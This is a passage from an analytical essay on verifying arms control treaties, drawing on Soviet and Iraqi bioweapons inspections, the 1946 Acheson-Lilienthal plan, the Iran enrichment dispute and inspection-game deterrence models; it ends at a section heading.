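The accident at Sverdlovsk gave outsiders more evidence. In April 1979 workers at a military site in the city failed to replace a ventilation filter, and dried anthrax escaped, about 100 grams by Smithson's account. Dozens of people downwind died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Within a year the US Defense Intelligence Agency had accounts from four Soviet informants. The most useful was a doctor who had talked to colleagues about patients whose symptoms didn't fit infection through food or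 a cut in the skin. Yet in 1986 the agency blamed an explosion that it said had released 10 kilograms, a hundred times Smithson's figure. Even in 1991 Meselson and colleagues treated the cause as unresolved, and noted that American officials had begun to admit they might never establish it. An outbreak may be the clearest sign of a hidden programme, but outsiders argued over this one for more than a decade because the Soviet government controlled the evidence.

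By the late 1980s American analysts believed that at least seven military facilities were involved in the Soviet biological weapons program and that its scientists were trying to engineer more dangerous microbes. The analysts were broadly right, but the CIA's head of arms control complained that the estimates had too often gone beyond the evidence.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the Soviet programme's institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. His account overturned the British and American belief that a state with nuclear weapons wouldn't bother with biological ones. Ken Alibek, formerly Biopreparat's deputy director, defected in 1992 with detailed knowledge of the factories, the engineered microbes and the plans for using them. One of the American scientists who questioned him dismissed part of his story as fantasy, and officials began to accept it only after a veteran of the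 old American weapons programme joined the interviews.

British and American experts visited seven of the sites in 1991, 1993 and 1994. The staff had cleaned up, hidden whatever they could move and memorised cover stories, but the visitors still saw chambers for testing how explosions spread microbes, unusual milling machines, and buildings with protective earth banks. They also saw that the biological containment was far stricter than the work their hosts described would need, and they concluded that the hosts were misrepresenting their research on plague.

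These visits are hard to reconcile with Mahley's claim that inspectors would learn nothing useful. They are much weaker evidence that inspectors can find hidden sites, because they followed Pasechnik's defection and his old institute was among the seven sites. Suspicion did not resolve the matter either. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in January 1992, but the Russian government soon returned to the story about contaminated meat, and the British and US governments did not press hard enough to force the programme to close. Outsiders have never seen inside Russia's core military biological sites. A 2025 US assessment concluded that Russia was extensively modernising facilities inherited from the Soviet programme.

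### Iraq before and after the inspectors

Iraq's programme employed only about 500 people. Israeli and American intelligence agencies began to warn of it in the late 1980s, and the bombing campaign of January 1991 was a rough test of how much they knew. Analysts had identified two of its sites, Salman Pak and Al Taji, and coalition aircraft bombed both. But the analysts had wrongly listed two other places as weapons producers, and bombs destroyed a baby milk factory that had nothing to do with the programme. Aircraft hit 19 storage bunkers but missed the places where Iraq had put its filled bombs and warheads. The analysts hadn't recognised Al Hakam, the main production plant, although it stood alone in the desert under heavy guard and was laid out like Iraq's chief chemical weapons complex.

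After the war, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) sent inspectors to find and eliminate Iraq's banned weapons. By then Iraq had destroyed its biological bombs and warheads and given Al Hakam a new cover story, that it made pesticide and animal-feed protein. It had also made its weapons scientists sign a document that threatened them with execution if they talked. Some inspectors realised on the first biological inspection that the Iraqis were not telling the truth.

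Iraq could change its account of its work more easily than the record of what it had bought. In 1988 a British company sold Iraq's health ministry about 40 tons of growth media, the nutrients on which microbes feed. Hospitals use growth media to identify infections, but each test takes very little, so hospital use didn't explain the amount. The shipment had gone to Iraq's weapons scientists. Iraq had also bought fermenters, spray dryers, filling machines and chambers in which animals could inhale test substances. Each has lawful uses, and Iraq had cover stories for its purchases, but the combination suited a weapons programme much better than a health service.

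Al Hakam's pesticide made little sense as a commercial product either. The factory dried it into a powder fine enough for a weapon, and farmers disliked it because they had to sprinkle it on each plant by hand. A company that depended on those farmers would probably have changed the product.

In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents. Smithson credits the admission to evidence that the inspectors had gathered over four years. Some of what emerged that year also came from Hussein Kamal, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had directed the weapons programme and defected to Jordan in August with some of its secrets. The inspectors could also ask for American satellite images and flights by U-2 spy planes. American analysts at first objected when the inspectors' findings contradicted their reading of the photographs, but they interpreted the images better after talking with people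 who had been inside the buildings.

American intelligence agencies were badly wrong again in 2002, when they stated with high confidence that Iraq had an active biological programme, larger than before the 1991 war, with production units on trucks and a train. The claim about mobile units rested on a single defector, codenamed Curveball. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no such units and no active programme. American officials had believed Curveball after doubting Alibek, who was largely right. Telling a reliable informant from an unreliable one usually requires on-site inspection.

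### The reply, and what it leaves out

Smithson takes the Iraqi case as proof that biological inspections can work. She draws on declassified intelligence, UN reports and her own fieldwork, which includes visits to 16 Soviet weapons facilities and interviews with more than 100 Soviet weapons scientists, a few Iraqi ones and dozens of UNSCOM inspectors. This is good evidence about what went on inside the Soviet and Iraqi programmes. But she chose programmes that outsiders eventually exposed, and both were large enough to leave a trail of buildings, purchases and people. A team of twenty in a university basement would leave a much smaller trail. Smithson compares the search for such places to looking for a needle in a haystack, and wants intelligence agencies to consult former weapons scientists and people whose jobs take them from one laboratory to another, such as equipment installers.

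Meselson and colleagues had proposed a different kind of check in 1991. States would do no secret work at declared biological sites, so that visitors could test for openness instead of trying to prove the absence of a weapon. A visitor who may enter any room and talk to any member of staff can soon tell whether the hosts have something to hide, and a foreign scientist or safety officer who works there for longer could judge this even better. The group also proposed that more laboratories file declarations, and that governments consider challenge inspections for biology once they had settled the rules for chemical inspections.

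The proposal asks governments to give up secret laboratory work on biological defence. Ten years later, the United States considered giving it up far too dangerous. Meselson and colleagues thought that openness would bring greater security in the long run. Neither side could measure this, since it depends on how much an enemy would learn from the research and how many rivals openness would reassure. A more practical weakness is that the rule covers only declared sites. In information exchanges that members had begun a few years earlier, the Soviet Union reported eight research centres with the highest level of containment and described none as military. That description gave very little assurance, because Biopreparat was running weapons work under a civilian name.

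The industry experts' plan, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) published in 2004, deals with Mahley's worries about companies in more detail. Inspectors with long experience of the industry would spend about five days at a plant, where they would tour the site, examine the collection of microbes and sample the final product. They would then read the plant's records and interview staff, looking for anything that didn't fit normal scientific or commercial practice. If, for example, the records showed that the plant bought far more nutrients than its sales could explain, the inspectors would ask the production staff where the rest had gone. The company could black out confidential information unrelated to the treaty.

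The experts counted 16 similarities between this procedure and the Food and Drug Administration inspections that American drug companies already accept. They thought it would be more burdensome only in the size of the team and possibly the length of the visit. One colleague from the chemical industry estimated that the chemical treaty would be 10 to 100 times as hard to monitor as the nuclear treaty, and the biological treaty 100 to 1,000 times as hard.

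CSIS presented the plan as a hypothesis to test in trial inspections and had no results to report. The plan's preface has the initials A.E.S., which match Amy E. Smithson's, so the plan and her later study probably don't independently support inspection.

The two historical cases support the experts' view that people who know the industry can often recognise a weapons site once they are inside, even after the hosts have prepared for them. In Iraq this took repeated visits over several years, which matters if others must act before the weapons are ready. The cases give much weaker support for the view that inspectors can find a site unaided. Defectors exposed the Soviet programme, and the inspectors in Iraq were searching a defeated country with the help of American aircraft.

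This is evidence that *r*, the chance of recognising a site in the earlier multiplication, can be fairly high. Mahley's case rested mainly on the small shares of sites that states would declare (*f*) and inspectors would visit (*v*). Better inspectors can't do much about those shares, but a good tip can, because it directs inspectors to the right site. Mahley was probably right that routine visits would seldom catch a hidden biological programme, but wrong to conclude that inspectors would have no useful role. They would be most valuable for following up leads, which requires a right to enter undeclared sites as well as declared ones.

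### The talks since 2022

The convention's members have not agreed on any such right. In 2022 they set up a working group to find ways of strengthening the treaty, with compliance and verification among its seven topics. It first met in March 2023, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). The group works by consensus, so a single government can block progress, as Guthrie explains in *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). It had not adopted a final report by December 2025, when Guthrie (2025) reported that it would continue into 2026.

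By the second day of the August 2026 session, delegates had provisionally agreed 90.6 percent of the draft report. The talks were further from success than that figure suggests, because agreement on separate paragraphs binds nobody if the whole report fails, and the chair had set aside several of the hardest disputes. The United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification, and Russia and Iran had raised objections at recent sessions. The meeting ended with only a brief procedural report, as Guthrie recounts in *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

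The group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the members' annual meeting follows on 14 to 16 December. Any report then goes to a review conference in 2027. The chair warned in August that decisions not ready to take effect at that conference might have to wait for the next one, in 2032. Even if the group succeeds completely, the convention might still have no inspectors, because the two new bodies that members have been considering since 2022 would review scientific developments and promote cooperation in peaceful biology.

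The US government has proposed developing an AI system to monitor compliance. Smithson mentions the proposal but doesn't describe how the system would work. Presumably it would search trade records, scientific papers and satellite images for suspicious patterns. Suppose it examined 20,000 sites, one of them a weapons plant, and raised a false alarm at 1 percent of the innocent ones. It would flag about 200 innocent sites. If it also flagged the weapons plant, inspectors could find the plant by visiting about 200 sites instead of 20,000, but without inspectors, governments would have no good way to tell which accusation was true. Nor could anyone be sure of the error rate, because there are so few known weapons plants on which to test the system. Smithson also thinks the convention would still need inspections, both to provide firm evidence and to dismantle whatever the system helped to find.

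## The case for banning the lawful activities that give cover

The 200 innocent sites in that example would attract suspicion because they do lawful work that resembles weapons work. If a treaty banned that work too, few innocent sites would remain. Any working plant would be a violation, so no one would have to establish what it was for.

American officials considered this approach within months of the first atomic bombs. In early 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants how the United Nations might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, led the group. Its physicist was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bombs. According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), the consultants first looked for an inspection system that would provide security, but concluded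 that none would as long as countries could lawfully develop atomic energy for themselves.

### The 1946 plan

One of the consultants' examples was a reactor that makes plutonium. If a treaty let a country run one for heat and power but forbade it to put the plutonium in a bomb, the country would own the reactor and the material, and only inspectors and its own good faith would keep it from making a weapon. The consultants thought no inspection could make this reasonably safe, and that the rule itself would encourage rivals to cheat.

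*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* recommended giving the dangerous work to a new international body, the Atomic Development Authority. It would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, and it alone would run the mines, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors. A country that opened its own uranium mine would be in violation, whatever the ore was for. The report calls such a mine a "red light" because other countries wouldn't have to wait for evidence that anyone was misusing the ore.

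*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed giving the Authority a monopoly on only the dangerous activities. It argued that a complete monopoly would be hard to live under and would encourage some of the same suspicion and deceit as inspection. It called an activity dangerous if it helped with any of the main problems in making a bomb, which are getting the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235, and building the weapon. Mining and refining uranium, enriching it, making plutonium and studying atomic explosives would therefore belong to the Authority. Countries and companies could still use radioactive tracers in medicine and run small research reactors. With some supervision, they could also run power reactors on fuel from the Authority.

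The consultants offered this as an answer to the objection that a ban would sacrifice the benefits of atomic energy, but it was only a partial one. They estimated that the Authority would have to produce about half of all atomic power itself, because the safe reactors would run on material from the dangerous ones.

The dividing line also depended on the consultants' assumption that the Authority could "denature" its plutonium and uranium-235, so that they would still work in a reactor but not in a bomb. The consultants believed that reversing this would require a complex plant, and that a country that seized the fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons. The assumption has held up fairly well for uranium, since ordinary reactor fuel contains too little uranium-235 for a bomb, but it failed for plutonium. The US government later disclosed that in 1962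 it had exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium. The consultants had warned that discoveries might move the line, and they wanted the Authority to do its own research, even on explosives, so that it would learn of such discoveries first.

A country might still build a secret plant, but *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argues that the whole effort, from mine to bomb, would be too large to hide. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the country to grant access.

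In 1946 this was plausible. The American enrichment plants at Oak Ridge were enormous and used vast amounts of electricity, although the consultants noted that no law of nature required either. A modern centrifuge plant needs far less power, so the argument now depends much more on detecting the supply of uranium. That is harder than it would have been under the plan, because many countries already hold uranium that no international authority has ever owned.

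The Authority's plants would also have to be located in some country, and the host could seize them. The consultants regarded a seizure as an unmistakable warning, and they wanted to spread the plants among countries so that no host gained an advantage. But a country that seized a plant would have a working one immediately, a much better start than having to build one in secret.

### How the plan failed

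President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an adviser to several presidents, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch accepted most of it but added that violators would face "immediate and certain" punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles* objected that a country willing to commit a major violation would probably refuse its punishment too.

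On 19 June 1946, five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban nuclear weapons and then consider how to check compliance. He also refused to give up the veto. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that under the American plan, the United States would reduce its arsenal in stages, each following a further step in international control. The United States would therefore have kept atomic bombs for some years while other countries gave up the right to do the work that leads to one. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, called the plan a device for preserving the American monopoly.

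At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The approval had no effect because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. The talks continued until November 1949 (Wu, 1972, *The Baruch Plan*). By then the Soviet Union had exploded its own bomb.

A more generous offer would probably have failed as well. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb. He approved a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies in November 1946, after a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose all verification. However, the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, cautions that this doesn't mean he thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin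 would not have given up his bomb and had understood that Truman would not give up his.

Nobody ever tried the plan, so its failure is not evidence about whether a ban would have exposed secret work. It does show that such a ban requires a large concession from a country that is behind, which has to give up the means of catching up before it can be sure that the leader will disarm.

### What a ban does to the evidence

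The consultants argued that it is easier to notice a banned operation than to tell whether someone is running a permitted one unlawfully. An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference could be.

In a hypothetical world of 1,000 countries, 50 (5 percent) have a hidden weapons programme. Intelligence agencies look for a certain suspicious purchase and see one in 30 of those 50 countries (60 percent). If the related civilian industry is lawful, innocent companies buy the same goods, so the agencies also see such a purchase in 285 of the 950 innocent countries (30 percent). Only 30 of the 315 countries with a sighting, or about 10 percent, have a hidden programme.

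Now suppose a treaty bans the civilian industry, and sightings in innocent countries fall to 2 percent, or 19 countries. The agencies would then have 49 sightings, of which 30 are genuine, so the chance of a hidden programme after a sighting is about 61 percent. In general,

chance of a hidden programme after a sighting = *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the chance before the sighting, *h* is the share of hidden programmes in which agencies see the purchase, and *f* is the share of innocent countries in which they see it. The ban works entirely by reducing *f*. Inspectors would have 49 leads to follow up instead of 315, and a government accused on the strength of one would find it much harder to offer an innocent explanation.

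The ban does not help agencies detect the 20 hidden programmes in which they saw no purchase. If agencies see no purchase in a country, the chance that it has a hidden programme is about 3 percent without the ban and 2 percent with it.

A violator may also become more careful once it can no longer pass its purchases off as civilian, so a ban can reduce the number of violators caught even though it makes each sighting stronger evidence. If agencies then see the purchase in only 20 percent of hidden programmes, a sighting still raises the chance of a hidden programme to about 34 percent, more than three times the figure without a ban. But the agencies would miss 40 of the 50 programmes.

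The fall in *f* from 30 to 2 percent also depends on the goods having almost no lawful use outside the banned industry, and vacuum pumps have many. If banning enrichment lowered *f* for pump purchases only from 30 to 20 percent, the chance of a hidden programme after a sighting would rise from about 10 percent to about 14 percent, which would hardly justify closing an industry.

### Where a ban would be affordable

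A ban is more disruptive when more people rely on the activity it forbids. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) provides a way to compare technologies that helps show where a ban might work, though it doesn't propose banning civilian technology.

Vaynman and Volpe first ask how easily outsiders can tell a military version of a technology from a civilian one. This depends on what the two versions look like, how people develop and deploy them, and how quickly an owner could convert one into the other. They also ask how deeply the technology is built into the armed forces and the economy, which they judge by its range of uses and its cost. A rival needs closer inspection to be sure of compliance when the two versions are hard to tell apart, and that inspection exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is deeply built in. Agreement is hardest when both problems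 are present.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with a mix of checks | Warships and aircraft: agreements that states check from outside or with limited inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006 and space technology since 1970: no agreement |

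Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 military technologies, splitting some by period to make 29 cases. They found that 23 cases strongly supported the theory, one supported it moderately, and five were neutral. The result is impressive, but they scored the technologies themselves and also judged how well each outcome fitted the theory.

The two cases that matter most here, modern biological and chemical technology, are also the least clear. Vaynman and Volpe give them the same scores, judging that in both fields military and civilian work is hard to tell apart, military uses are few, and civilian uses are many. Yet they place biology in the worst group and chemistry in a better one, so the scores alone can't explain why the chemical treaty has inspectors and the biological treaty does not.

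The theory is still useful for judging bans. Banning a lawful activity that resembles forbidden work makes the forbidden work easier to recognise, and the ban does the least harm when the lawful activity has few uses. Uranium enrichment is a good candidate because it has few uses besides reactors and bombs. Fermentation is a very poor candidate because banning it would close much of the food and drug industries. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be widely used and its military and civilian uses to be hard to tell apart. If they are right, a broad ban on AI chips would also do a lot of harm to lawful users.

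The United States once refused to give up even a single valuable civilian machine that could also serve as a weapon. In 1978 and 1979, American and Soviet negotiators discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons. The Soviet side repeatedly asked for the ban to include the American Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also damage it. The Americans refused because they regarded the shuttle as civilian, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviet Union to check that.

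Sometimes a design change makes it possible to tell the military and civilian versions of a technology apart without a ban. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme, and talks in 1964 on freezing missile numbers failed largely because the Americans wanted to inspect both. By the early 1970s the missiles were going into underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and stayed on open pads. The Americans could then tell them apart and stopped demanding inspections, which made the first missile limits easier to negotiate.

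### Chemical agents and reactor fuel

The Chemical Weapons Convention comes close to banning Schedule 1 chemicals such as sarin. It sets the one-ton limit and confines nearly all production to a few small, approved facilities. At the main one, no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, so anyone making sarin in a full-sized industrial vessel is breaking the rules, whatever the stated purpose. The one-ton limit is also far below the smallest stock that Tucker considers militarily significant.

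The restrictions disrupt civilian work slightly. Saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, is on the list, and laboratories need tiny amounts of it for food safety tests. The convention required members to give 30 days' notice before transferring a Schedule 1 chemical, which hindered these tests, so members relaxed the rule for amounts of 5 milligrams or less.

The convention still allows most of the lawful activities that could hide weapons work, including running pesticide plants and making the bulk chemicals that industry needs. The list can also fall behind the science, as the consultants of 1946 expected any such line would. The nerve agents known as Novichoks were always illegal as weapons under the convention's general ban, but members didn't add them to Schedule 1 until 2019, the year after one was used in an attack in Salisbury, England.

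Governments have tried to make national enrichment plants unnecessary. A plant large enough to fuel one big power reactor could instead make enough highly enriched uranium for 20 or more bombs a year. A country with one or two reactors can usually buy fuel more cheaply than it can make it, and if it could rely on that supply, it would have a weaker civilian reason to build its own plant.

The IAEA has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan since 2019. The reserve can hold 90 tons, about enough for one large reactor, and a country in good standing can buy from it if its normal supply fails. Russia supplies the fuel for Iran's Bushehr reactor and also takes it back after use, so that Iran cannot extract the plutonium.

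These arrangements are not bans. Many countries without nuclear weapons objected to any scheme that would require them to surrender rights under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a country can use the IAEA's reserve without promising not to enrich. If a country with a secure fuel supply builds an enrichment plant, its motives are more questionable. But it may simply not trust its suppliers, so the plant is much weaker evidence that it wants weapons than it would be under the 1946 plan.

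The United Arab Emirates accepted such a ban in a 2009 agreement with the United States, promising not to enrich uranium or extract plutonium on its territory. A centrifuge plant there would now be a clear violation. The Emirates did not want to be the only country in its region to give up enrichment, so it also secured the right to ask for new terms if the United States gave a neighbour a better deal.

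### Zero enrichment in Iran

Since 2025 the United States has demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether. Its chief negotiator, Steve Witkoff, said in May 2025 that it could not accept even 1 percent of an enrichment capability, because enrichment makes a weapon possible. The demand has a sound technical basis, since turning natural uranium into reactor fuel takes roughly two-thirds of the enrichment work needed to turn it into bomb material. A country with a large stock of lawful fuel has therefore already done most of that work.

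Iran had enriched uranium well beyond the level needed for power reactor fuel. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Iran's Araghchi seeks diplomatic end to war; Trump deems proposed terms unacceptable* (2026). That stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's significant quantity.

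Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, rejected zero enrichment in February 2026, two days after a round of talks in Oman. He said that Iran's position came from "a desire for independence and dignity" and was not merely technical or economic, according to The National's *Araghchi insists Iran's right to nuclear enrichment is non-negotiable* (2026). He offered to discuss ways to build trust that enrichment would stay peaceful. Three weeks later the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

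Iran also has a practical reason to distrust foreign suppliers. In the 1970s it bought a share in a French enrichment plant, but after the 1979 revolution it never received any of the fuel. The attacks have probably strengthened this distrust, since they came while Iran was negotiating. They may also have convinced some Iranians that a country without the means to make a bomb is easier to attack.

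Both sides can cite Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It protects peaceful nuclear work "without discrimination", which helps Iran's case because Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil enrich uranium and have no nuclear weapons. But it protects only work that conforms with the treaty's ban on acquiring nuclear weapons, and it doesn't mention enrichment. Supporters of the American demand add that Iran broke its safeguards obligations by hiding nuclear work, some of which outsiders exposed in 2002. In 2006 the Security Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment.

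That history is a good reason to treat Iran more strictly than Japan. But it supports a long suspension better than a permanent ban, because the Council's stated aim was to restore confidence in Iran's intentions. The 1946 plan would eventually have bound every country, including the United States. A ban on Iran alone could not be defended as equal treatment, so it would depend more on pressure or on what Iran gets in return.

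In 2025 the negotiators also discussed a regional consortium that would enrich uranium for several countries. This would have revived part of the 1946 plan, but Iran insisted on continuing to enrich on its own soil. Foreign partners and staff might notice misuse of a shared plant in Iran, but Iran could expel them and keep the machines.

The dispute has since widened to include Iran's existing uranium. In April 2026 an Iranian deputy foreign minister said that none of it would go to the United States (AP, *Iranian official says US ‘maximalist’ demands stall face-to-face talks*, 2026). By November, according to a single unnamed official, the United States wanted a detailed plan for eliminating the stock and written guarantees that Iran would not resume enrichment. The Saudi channel Al Arabiya quoted the official, and Profile's *Переговоры США и Ирана зашли в тупик из-за споров об уране* (2026)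 relayed the account in Russian.

Iran insists on keeping its highly enriched uranium in the country, but its officials have suggested diluting it under IAEA supervision. This is a modern version of the denaturing proposed in 1946. Diluted uranium would be useless for a bomb if Iran had no centrifuges, but Iran could reverse the dilution if it kept a large enrichment plant. At the start of December, Iran and the United States were no closer to agreeing on the stockpile or on enrichment. Iran would return to nuclear talks only after the United States had met its other conditions, according to The Business Times' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue after talks finish* (2026). The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reports that a Qatari official still hoped to revive negotiations.

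Even if Iran accepted zero enrichment, it could build a hidden plant. It has people who know how to make centrifuges, and nobody outside Iran is sure how much of its uranium enriched to 60 percent survived the attacks. A plant that started with that material would need to do far less enrichment than one that started with natural uranium, so it could be smaller and finish sooner. A ban would make any such plant a clear violation if someone found it, but inspectors would first have to account for the existing stock and would need the right to search beyond declared sites.

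Under a ban, inspectors might also lose some of what they learn from lawful enrichment. When a country enriches openly, inspectors visit its plants regularly and can get to know the staff, equipment and suppliers. If those visits ended when the plants closed, inspectors could be less likely to notice a secret replacement. A zero-enrichment agreement would therefore need to keep inspectors in the country long after the last declared centrifuge had stopped, with access to the workshops that once made centrifuge parts.

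## The case for deterring violations with sanctions

A government considering a hidden plant has to think about how likely others are to find it and what they would do if they did. Supporters of sanctions accept that inspectors will miss some sites, but argue that most governments will still keep a treaty if they expect discovery to harm them much more than the weapons would help them.

### How likely punishment has to be

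Suppose that a government gains *G* if it cheats and gets away with it, and that punishment would cost it *S*. Let *p* be the chance that others detect the violation, and *q* the chance that they then punish the government and deny it the gain. The government has a chance *pq* of losing *S* and a chance 1 − *pq* of gaining *G*, so the expected value of cheating is

(1 − *pq*)*G* − *pqS*

If keeping the treaty is worth zero, cheating doesn't pay when this is negative, which happens when

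*pq* > *G* / (*G* + *S*)

For example, if *G* is 10 and *S* is 30, *pq* has to exceed 0.25. If *q* is 0.4, the chance of detection must be above 0.625. If *q* is 0.2, it would have to be above 1.25, which is impossible, so even inspectors who found every hidden site could not deter this government. If punishment were certain to follow detection, a detection chance just over 0.25 would be enough.

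A heavier penalty can make up for weaker inspection if countries remain as willing to impose it. Tripling *S* to 90 lowers the threshold to 0.1. But severe penalties usually also hurt the countries that impose them, through lost trade or the risk of war, so those countries may be less willing to act. If tripling the penalty cut *q* from 0.4 to 0.15, the detection chance would have to be about 0.67, slightly higher than before.

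The penalty also has to arrive before the state finishes its weapons. If it arrives later, the state suffers *S* but keeps *G*. The penalty then deters cheating only when the chance of detection and punishment exceeds *G*/*S*, which is a third in this example. If *G* is larger than *S*, even certain punishment won't deter the state.

Inspectors can deter cheating by making it less worthwhile, even if they never find anything. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) therefore counts the effect of inspections on the value of cheating as well as on the chance of detection. If hiding a site reduces the value of cheating by 4 units, whether or not anyone finds the site, the threshold in the example falls from 0.25 to 0.15.

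### What false alarms change

Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s. In an inspection game, an inspector and an inspected state each choose what to do in the light of what the other is likely to do. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same threshold for a simple case in which punishment always follows detection. He then adds false alarms, which make honesty less attractive because an honest state can suffer from them too. If a false alarm has probability *α* and costs the state *f*, the chance of detection must exceed

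(*G* + *αf*) / (*G* + *S*)

With *G* and *S* unchanged, a 20 percent chance of losing 10 units to a false alarm raises the threshold from 0.25 to 0.30.

A second difficulty is that false alarms also harm the inspector. An inspector who was sure the state was complying would stop inspecting to avoid them, and the state could then cheat safely. In this version of the game, the state therefore cheats some of the time. Suppose the inspector's benefit from catching a violation is ten times the harm from a false alarm, and an inspection has a 60 percent chance of detecting a violation. Avenhaus's formula then gives a probability of cheating of about 0.8 percent if the false alarm rate is 5 percent, and about 3 percent if it is 20 percent.

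The inspector can do better by committing in advance. Inspectors can usually decide how strong a signal should trigger an alarm, as with the neutron count at Menzingen. A lower threshold catches more violations but causes more false alarms. Avenhaus shows that an inspector who always inspects and credibly announces the threshold beforehand can set it just low enough that the state no longer gains by cheating, and so complies. Routine inspections under a treaty come fairly close to such a commitment, but challenge inspections don't, because a government has to decide each time whether to request one.

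*Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2011) applies the idea to a nuclear plant that inspectors visit twice a year without warning, before a thorough check at the end of the year. The operator gains more the longer a violation goes unnoticed. If the two visits never miss a violation or raise a false alarm, the operator complies as long as the penalty is at least a third of the gain from a full year of undetected cheating. Without the visits, the penalty would have to be at least the full year's gain. If each visit has a 50 percent chance of missing a violation, the required penalty is half the year's gain. It rises to about 63 percent if the expected loss from false alarms at each visit is also a tenth of that gain.

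Avenhaus and Krieger expect false alarms to do much less harm than this, and conclude that inspectors can ignore that harm when they schedule visits. That is reasonable at a declared plant, where the two sides can normally clear up a false alarm by measuring again, but much less so when governments suspect a secret programme. False reports about Iraq's biological weapons, for example, helped the United States make its case for an invasion.

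Governments sometimes try to avoid this danger by waiting for proof. American officials wanted systems that would give unambiguous evidence about Soviet compliance, but O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, argued that a more ambiguous system can deter violations better and even cause fewer false alarms. To see how it could deter better, suppose one system proves 30 percent of violations and gives no evidence of the rest, and governments always act on proof. Another gives strong but disputable evidence of 80 percent of violations, and governments act on it half the time. A violator's chance of being punished is 30 percent under the first system and 40 percent under the second. The second system loses this advantage if governments act only on proof.

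### Iklé's question

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought that negotiators worried too much about detecting violations and too little about what would follow. Iklé (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection may not deter a government unless it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. He made the point again in "After Detection—What?", an article in the January 1961 issue of *Foreign Affairs*.

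*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts 2001) reviews Iklé's answers. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. He thought economic and political sanctions would affect cautious governments more than adventurous ones, and that the injured country would find them hard to sustain because it would have other policies to protect. The injured country could also build the weapons it would have had without the treaty. To the cheater, Iklé wrote, this response would look like "heads you lose, tails we're even". If others only restore the earlier balance, *S* is zero and the threshold becomes 1, so the violator loses nothing by trying.

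Iklé concluded that the injured country had to be ready to go further, by spending more on defence and risking an arms race. This would hurt it as well as the violator, and he doubted that governments would do it.

In *The Verification Issue*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dewey (1987) claimed that events had confirmed this pessimism. American satellites had found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences. According to Dewey, the Soviet Union suffered almost no political or military consequences for its violations, and Western trade and finance continued. He was arguing for strict terms in the next missile treaty and wrote before the dispute ended. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the radar was a violation and agreed to dismantle it, about six years after the Americans had found it.

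Another problem is that a violation of a treaty with many members may threaten only a few of them. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had shown little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members little in Iraq's. Several American accusations had also failed to convince allies, including the claim that a factory the United States bombed in Sudan in 1998 was making weapons. He added that doubting the evidence can be a convenient way for a government to avoid joining in the punishment.

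### From a finding to a penalty

A nuclear case passes through several bodies before the UN imposes sanctions. The IAEA's inspectors report to its director-general, who informs the agency's 35-member board. If the board finds the state in non-compliance, it can report the state to the Security Council. Binding sanctions need nine of the council's 15 votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. For the sanctions to deter violations, governments must then enforce them on their own companies, and the violator must lose what it gained.

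*q* depends on all of these steps. If the board has an 80 percent chance of making a finding, the Council then has an 80 percent chance of acting, and each of the last two steps has the same chance, *q* is only about 0.41 (0.8⁴).

The veto makes *q* vary greatly between countries. A permanent member can block sanctions against itself or a friend, as Russia and China did in February 2017 when they vetoed sanctions on Syria for using chemical weapons. A country without such a protector has much more to fear from an adverse finding. Governments can also impose sanctions on their own. The best evidence that sanctions deter weapons programmes comes from sanctions that the United States has threatened or imposed.

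### What American sanctions may have prevented

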